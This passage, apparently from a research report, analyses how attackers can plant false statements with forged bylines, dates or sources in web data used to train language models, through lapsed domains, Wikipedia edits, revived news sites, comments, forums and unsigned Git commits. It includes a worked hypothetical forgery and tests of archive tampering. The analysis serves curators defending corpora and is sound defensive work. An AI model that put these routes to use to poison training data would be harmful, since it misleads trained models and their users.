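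Another suggestion is to compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier. New comments are normal on an active site, so a new comment alone is weak evidence of planting. Similar comments appearing at about the same time on hundreds of unrelated old articles would be much stronger evidence. The comparison is impossible for pages the crawler has only just found.

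Where several copies exist, the risk depends on which one the curator keeps. The most recent copy, which Olmo 3's developers kept, tends to have the most comments. Keeping the oldest copy would avoid anything planted later, but would also miss the publisher's corrections to the article.

To stop planted text before it is crawled, Graf and colleagues recommend that site owners require accounts, limit how quickly people can post, and flag repetitive comments. Owners already have a reason to do this because spam annoys their readers, and a change to WordPress could protect many sites at once. These measures would do little about r/poisonai, whose members already have accounts and, according to Reddit, are not breaking its rules.

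## Which routes let an attacker set the author, date or source

The routes differ in which of the author, date and source the attacker can set and which the planted text inherits from where it is posted. Someone who comments under a newspaper article can get a false statement into a corpus under the newspaper's address without forging anything. Someone who buys the newspaper's lapsed domain gets the same address and can also write the byline and the date.

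The table compares the six routes and adds code repositories, another common source of training text. "Sets" means the attacker chooses the value, "inherits" means the text receives a value somebody else supplied, and "cannot touch" means the value comes from a clock or program outside the attacker's control. Each entry also has a grade for the type of evidence behind it. Demonstrated entries rest on researchers' tests of training data or of the tools that prepare it. Observed entries describe what people have done on the web for other purposes, such as fraud. Inferred entries follow from how the systems work, but no test has confirmed them.

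| Route | Author | Publication date | Source | Crawl date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain in a dataset index | Inherits any name in the index, otherwise sets (inferred) | Inherits any date in the index, otherwise sets (inferred) | Inherits the listed address (demonstrated) | Cannot touch (inferred) |
| Wikipedia edit | Cannot touch, as articles have no byline (inferred) | Inherits the time of the edit or the dump (inferred) | Inherits Wikipedia's name (observed) | Cannot touch (inferred) |
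| Revived site | Sets (observed) | Sets (observed) | Inherits the old publication's address (observed) | Cannot touch (inferred) |
| New content farm | Sets (observed) | Sets (inferred) | Sets the site name, at a new address (observed) | Cannot touch (inferred) |
| Comment | Inherits the article's author (inferred) | Inherits the article's date (inferred) | Inherits the host site's address (demonstrated) | Cannot touch (inferred) |
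| Forum post | Sets the account name (observed) | Cannot touch (inferred) | Inherits the forum's address (observed) | Cannot touch (inferred) |
| Code repository | Sets, if the commit is unsigned (inferred) | Sets (inferred) | Inherits the host's address (inferred) | Cannot touch (inferred) |

The last column is the same for every route because the crawler or dump software sets the capture date from its own clock. An attacker can choose when to plant the text but cannot get a capture dated earlier than that. Curators can still introduce a false date if they date a page by when its address was first crawled, because new text on a revived domain could then receive a date from the old owner's time.

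### Bylines, site names and inherited labels

The entries for indexed domains extend to text what Carlini and colleagues described for images, where the buyer of a lapsed domain cannot change the captions in the index. If a curator published a similar index of news articles that listed each article's address, writer and date, the buyer's text would receive the old article's writer and date, whatever the new page stated. Users could prevent this by checking a hash. To get a particular name, the buyer would have to find a lapsed domain whose entry already had it. If the index listed only addresses, each user's extractor would read the byline and date from the new page, so the buyer could set both.

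Owners of revived sites and content farms have the most freedom to set these details. Haas found that the owners of the Ashland Daily Tidings even changed the names on stories already online. Corpora like FineWeb drop such bylines, but others keep them. For *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed all of CC-News, Common Crawl's separate news archive, into 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026. They used trafilatura to extract each article's text, title, author and date, and 75.1% of the articles have a byline.

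The news crawler finds articles through feeds and sitemaps, and Lazzaroni and colleagues did no further filtering by source, so a revived newspaper with a working feed would qualify just as a real one would. Its obscurity would not make it stand out, since about two thirds of the corpus's 103,052 domains are outside the million most popular on the web.

The bylines form 14.9 million different strings, which the researchers did not standardise. Two people called Anna Smith share one string, while a person who signs as both "Anna Smith" and "Dr Anna Smith" has two. A false byline joins the genuine articles as soon as the spelling matches. The average string has

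$$\frac{0.751 \times 1.357\ \text{billion}}{14.9\ \text{million}} \approx 68$$

articles. A typical writer probably has fewer, because the names of news agencies must account for a great many. A few dozen false articles could therefore be a large share of what the corpus attributes to one person.

A new content farm has no established reputation, but its owner can put another publisher's name in the page's code, as the Doppelganger sites appear to have done. A farm that reposts other people's articles replaces the original publisher's web address with its own.

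Wikipedia editors have much less control over the author, date and source. Articles have no byline, and the site's software records the time of each edit. A planted sentence is attributed to Wikipedia and, in a corpus built from a dump, carries the dump's date. The editor can still falsify an attribution inside the text, for example by writing that a named scientist made a claim in 2019 and citing a source that does not contain it. Checking the metadata would not reveal this, because every field in the curator's record would be correct.

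Graf and colleagues showed that an outsider's comment can end up in the same document as the article above it. If the curator then assigns one author and one date to each document, the comment should get the article's. This is an inference, because the researchers followed the text and did not examine author or date fields. In their test copy of WordPress, extraction also kept the commenter's user name, "TestUser0", on the line above the comment. A reader might infer from the name that someone else was speaking, but many sites let commenters type any name they like. This route also depends on the extractor keeping comments. Lazzaroni and colleagues describe their corpus as containing articles without comments, so it should not work there.

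On a forum page, each post has its own author and time, and the user can choose only the account name. But an extraction program that returns one author and one date for a whole thread might give every reply the name and date of the first post. A 2026 reply to a 2019 thread could then be dated 2019.

### Commit records in code repositories

Most programmers record changes to their code with a program called Git. Each recorded change, or commit, lists an author and a committer, with a date for each. Git takes these values from the programmer's computer and does not verify them, so an unsigned commit can carry any author and any date. GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, matches commits to accounts by e-mail address, so a commit with someone else's address can appear under that person's profile.

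A cryptographic signature ties a commit to the holder of a particular key, which makes it much harder to use another person's name. It does not confirm the date, because the signer sets the date and can choose any value. The host's record of when it received the commit is better evidence of the date, because the platform assigns it, as a forum does with its timestamps.

Forgery is also harder in an established project. Each commit includes a hash of the one before it, so nobody can insert a backdated commit into the middle of a public history without changing the identifier of every later commit. But the owner of a new repository can invent its whole history.

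A corpus of source files usually keeps only each file's contents and the repository's name, so it omits any forged commit author. Curators who also train on commit messages, or who date files by their latest commit, would pick up forged metadata.

### How software chooses a date

Trafilatura gets its dates from htmldate, a companion program by the same developer. Htmldate grew out of work on text collections for a German dictionary, whose editors wanted to know when people first used a given word (Barbaresi, 2020).

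The program first looks in the page's header, where many publishing systems put a date for other software to read. If it finds none, it searches the rest of the code for elements that mark a date, such as the "time" tag. If that also fails, it searches the visible text. In fast mode it accepts only precise patterns there, while in extensive mode it collects every possible date and picks the most probable. Finally, it checks that the date is plausible, and users can set the earliest and latest dates they will accept. All these cues come from the page, so the site's owner controls them and can choose a false date that passes the check, such as one in 2019.

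Barbaresi tested the program on 225 web pages, mostly in German, with dates that a person could clearly identify. In extensive mode, it returned a date for every page and was right for 88.9% of them, so about 25 dates were wrong even though nobody was trying to deceive it. In fast mode, it sometimes returned no date and was right for 82.7% of the pages. Other programs in the comparison were right for between 38.7% and 57.8%. The test measured whether a program could find the date on the page, so a forged date would have counted as a correct answer.

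Even when nobody has tampered with a page, its date can differ from when its text was written. In an example from Htmldate's documentation, the program dates a copy of the GNU General Public License, version 3, to 18 November 2016, although the licence came out in June 2007. For an undated "About" page at Creative Commons, the program returns a guess of 11 August 2017 in extensive mode and nothing with that mode off. If a page gives only a year, the program fills in 1 January.

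These fallback methods may create an exception to the table's entry for comments. If a page has no date in its header, htmldate searches the whole document, which may include comment timestamps and, in extensive mode, any dates that commenters have typed. A commenter might therefore set the article's date as well as inherit it. Neither Barbaresi's paper nor the work of Graf and colleagues reports a test of this.

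Incomplete dates are fairly common. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) describes a reconstruction of records missing from GDELT, a worldwide database of news coverage, for part of June and July 2025. In 15.7% of the reconstructed records, the extracted date gave the day but no time, and most of those dates came from the extractor's fallback method.

Researchers who need reliable dates often rank the cues by how far they trust them. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, wanted to remove evidence that had appeared after the claim it was supposed to check. They looked for dates for 5,565 pieces of web evidence and used the most trusted cue available for each:

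| Best available cue | Share of evidence |
|---|---|
| Date in the web address | 9.6% |
| Formal publication metadata | 28.8% |
| Other date tags | 1.7% |
| Only the time of an archive's capture | 40.5% |
| None | 19.4% |

The ranking makes sense for honest publishers, who rarely change an article's address after publication, but it offers no protection against a forger who owns the site and so chooses its addresses. Lu and Setiawan also tried the live page before any archived copy, so the new owner of a lapsed domain could have supplied the date. They did record which cue each date came from, so later users can discard dates from cues they don't trust.

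### Crawl dates and old text in new crawls

The crawl date gives curators an independent check, since a page shouldn't have a stated publication time later than its capture. This check never catches backdated articles, because their stated publication time is still earlier than the crawl. In *ReGKG-2025*, 8,062 records (2.9%) failed the check, possibly because of extraction errors or later changes to the pages.

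News crawlers usually capture articles soon after publication, which allows another check on an article's claimed date. Among articles in the GDELT reconstruction with a precise publication time, the median delay before Common Crawl captured them was 1.2 hours. Lazzaroni and colleagues found that the crawler captured most of their articles in the month of publication. An article dated 2019 that first appears in a news crawl in 2026 is therefore unusual, but it may be genuine because newspapers sometimes move their archives to new addresses. A curator should examine such articles before deleting them.

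The same delay would look ordinary in a general crawl, which contains a lot of old text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found this old text while investigating how recent a model's knowledge is, in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's wording each model predicted best. Models trained on the Pile did best on wording from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia dump that its curators had included three times. The RedPajama models did best on wording from mid-2019, even though their training data included a dump from 2023.

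To find the reason, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for close copies of the articles and matched each copy to the month whose version it most resembled. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, whose new releases contain many old versions and copies of pages. Deduplication had missed many of them, sometimes because of small differences in spacing or citation numbers.

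A page's address was also an unreliable guide to where its text came from. RefinedWeb's curators had excluded wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in the corpus under other sites' addresses. If other sites copied a false sentence from Wikipedia, later crawls could keep collecting it from them long after an editor had removed the original.

Cheng and colleagues could date the copies from their wording because Wikipedia keeps every version of its articles. Most websites publish no such history, so a curator who doubts a date has to look for an old capture in a web archive.

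### Archived pages as evidence of a date

If a trustworthy archive captured the same text in 2019, the text existed by then. A curator could accept a 2019 date only where such a capture exists, but strict date rules discard a lot of genuine material. Lu and Setiawan kept evidence only if its recovered date, or its capture date when none could be recovered, was no later than the claim. In one training set, this left 55% of the claims with no evidence. A missing capture also proves little, because archives have missed much of the web.

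*Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) showed that outsiders could change how old pages look in the Wayback Machine. An archived page often consists of many files from several domains. If one of those files is missing from the archive, or if the page fetches it from the live web, the current owner of its domain may be able to supply a different file.

A Reuters page from 2011 had used a domain that nobody owned by the time of the study. Lerner and colleagues bought the domain and used it to replace a headline and pictures on the archived page with implausible ones, which every visitor to that copy would have seen. They then switched the demonstration off. The replacement changed what visitors' browsers displayed but did not alter the archive's stored files.

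The Internet Archive responded by telling browsers not to load material from outside the Wayback Machine. It also added a feature that shows how a page's capture time differs from those of its parts. Lerner and colleagues believed the first change would block one of their three types of attack, and were still discussing defences against the others with the Wayback Machine's team.

Eight years later, site owners could still get around the restrictions. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (2025), Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues had eight archives copy websites they had set up, then tried to alter the copies. They succeeded with seven, including the Wayback Machine. The archived page contains code that loads new content from the site's owner whenever someone opens it (TU Braunschweig, *Memories at risk*, 2025). They failed with Archive.Today, which removes all interactive code from its copies.

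Kirchner and colleagues also found that a website could recognise the crawlers of all eight archives and send them different content from what human visitors saw. A capture from 2019 therefore shows what the server sent the archive, which may differ from what readers saw at the time.

The researchers notified the archives in April 2025. By the time the paper appeared that October, Perma.cc, which Harvard's library runs, had installed several fixes. The Internet Archive and Archive.Today had acknowledged the findings and were discussing what to do. Megalodon, a Japanese archive, had made changes during the study but left one way of viewing its pages unprotected.

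Neither attack would change text that Common Crawl has already stored, because extractors read the server's original reply without running the page's code. The attacks can mislead people who verify a date by opening an archived page in a browser, but they can avoid this by examining the stored file instead. The later attack works only if the owner put the code on the page before the archive copied it, so someone who starts in 2026 cannot use it to obtain a copy dated 2019.

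Whoever runs an archive can alter its stored files. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) describes a private archive called Michael's Evil Wayback, which copied a NASA page about carbon dioxide in July 2017. By October, that copy's content had changed. A capture date is therefore only as reliable as the organisation that recorded it, and matching copies in two independent archives are much stronger evidence than a single copy.

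### One false statement by every route

Suppose an attacker wants a corpus to record that Hanna Lind, an oceanographer, wrote on 14 May 2019 that the Moon has no effect on the tides. Lind is invented for this example. The attacker plants the statement on 31 October 2026, the Wikipedia dump starts the next day, and a crawler visits the other sites on 10 November. A curator who keeps four fields would receive these records:

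| Route | Address | Author | Date | Crawl or dump date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain, in an index with names and dates | The listed address | The writer named in the index | The date in the index | 10 November 2026 |
| Wikipedia edit | Wikipedia's article on tides | None | 31 October 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
| Revived newspaper | The newspaper's old domain | Hanna Lind | 14 May 2019 | 10 November 2026 |
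| New content farm | A new domain | Hanna Lind | 14 May 2019 | 10 November 2026 |
| Comment | The host site's domain | The article's writer | The article's date | 10 November 2026 |
| Forum post | The forum's domain | An account called HannaLind | 31 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Commit in a new repository | The code host's domain | Hanna Lind | 14 May 2019 | 10 November 2026 |

In every case, the attacker can write in the text that Lind made the claim in May 2019. If a corpus keeps only the address and the crawl date with the text, as FineWeb does, that sentence is the only place her name and the year appear. The Wikipedia edit would then be more useful to the attacker than the content farm, because both contain the same sentence but only Wikipedia has a respected address.

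A curator who selects documents by author and year would accept the revived newspaper, the content farm and the commit. If the curator also required an established news domain, only the revived newspaper would remain.

Each of these three forgeries leaves different evidence. A content farm on a domain registered in 2026 could not have published there in 2019, though an honest site might show the same mismatch if it moved old articles to a new domain. The revived newspaper is harder to catch because its domain existed in 2019. Its registration record may show a new start date if the old registration lapsed completely, and archived captures from before the takeover would show a different site. For the commit, the curator could check when the host received it or when the owner created the repository.

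The author, date and source recorded for a comment depend on which article the attacker chooses. If Lind had written a blog post in May 2019 that still accepted comments, a comment beneath it could inherit her name, the right month and a genuine address. The curator would find no forged field, because every field would be correct for the post. An old capture of the page would reveal the added comment only if somebody compared it with the later version.

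A comment can be attributed to the target only in narrow circumstances. The target must have written something at the right time on a page that still takes comments, the site's moderators must leave the comment up, and the extractor must merge it with the post instead of separating the two. But unlike reviving a newspaper, commenting costs nothing and doesn't require control of the site.

### Following a forged label into a corpus

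None of the studies of these routes traced a forged byline or date into a finished corpus. Those who searched for Pravda articles looked only for the network's sites, and the journalists who exposed the revived news sites documented the forged fields only on the pages themselves.

Graf and colleagues came closest, but they recorded only whether the text of planted comments survived. One group of their comments, headed "false attribution", consists of statements such as "I am ChatGPT", which could confuse a model about its own identity. The heading does not refer to the author field.

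Infini-News would make it fairly easy to test directly for forged names and dates. It records the author, stated date, crawl date and address of its articles, and it covers the period when the Ashland Daily Tidings and TUAW sites reappeared. A researcher with access could look up both domains and compare the names and dates with the real journalists' work. Finding Minihane's name on the Oregon stories, or Warren's on articles from before she joined TUAW, would show that a forged field can reach a finished corpus. Finding nothing would be harder to interpret, because the news crawler may never have discovered the sites' feeds.
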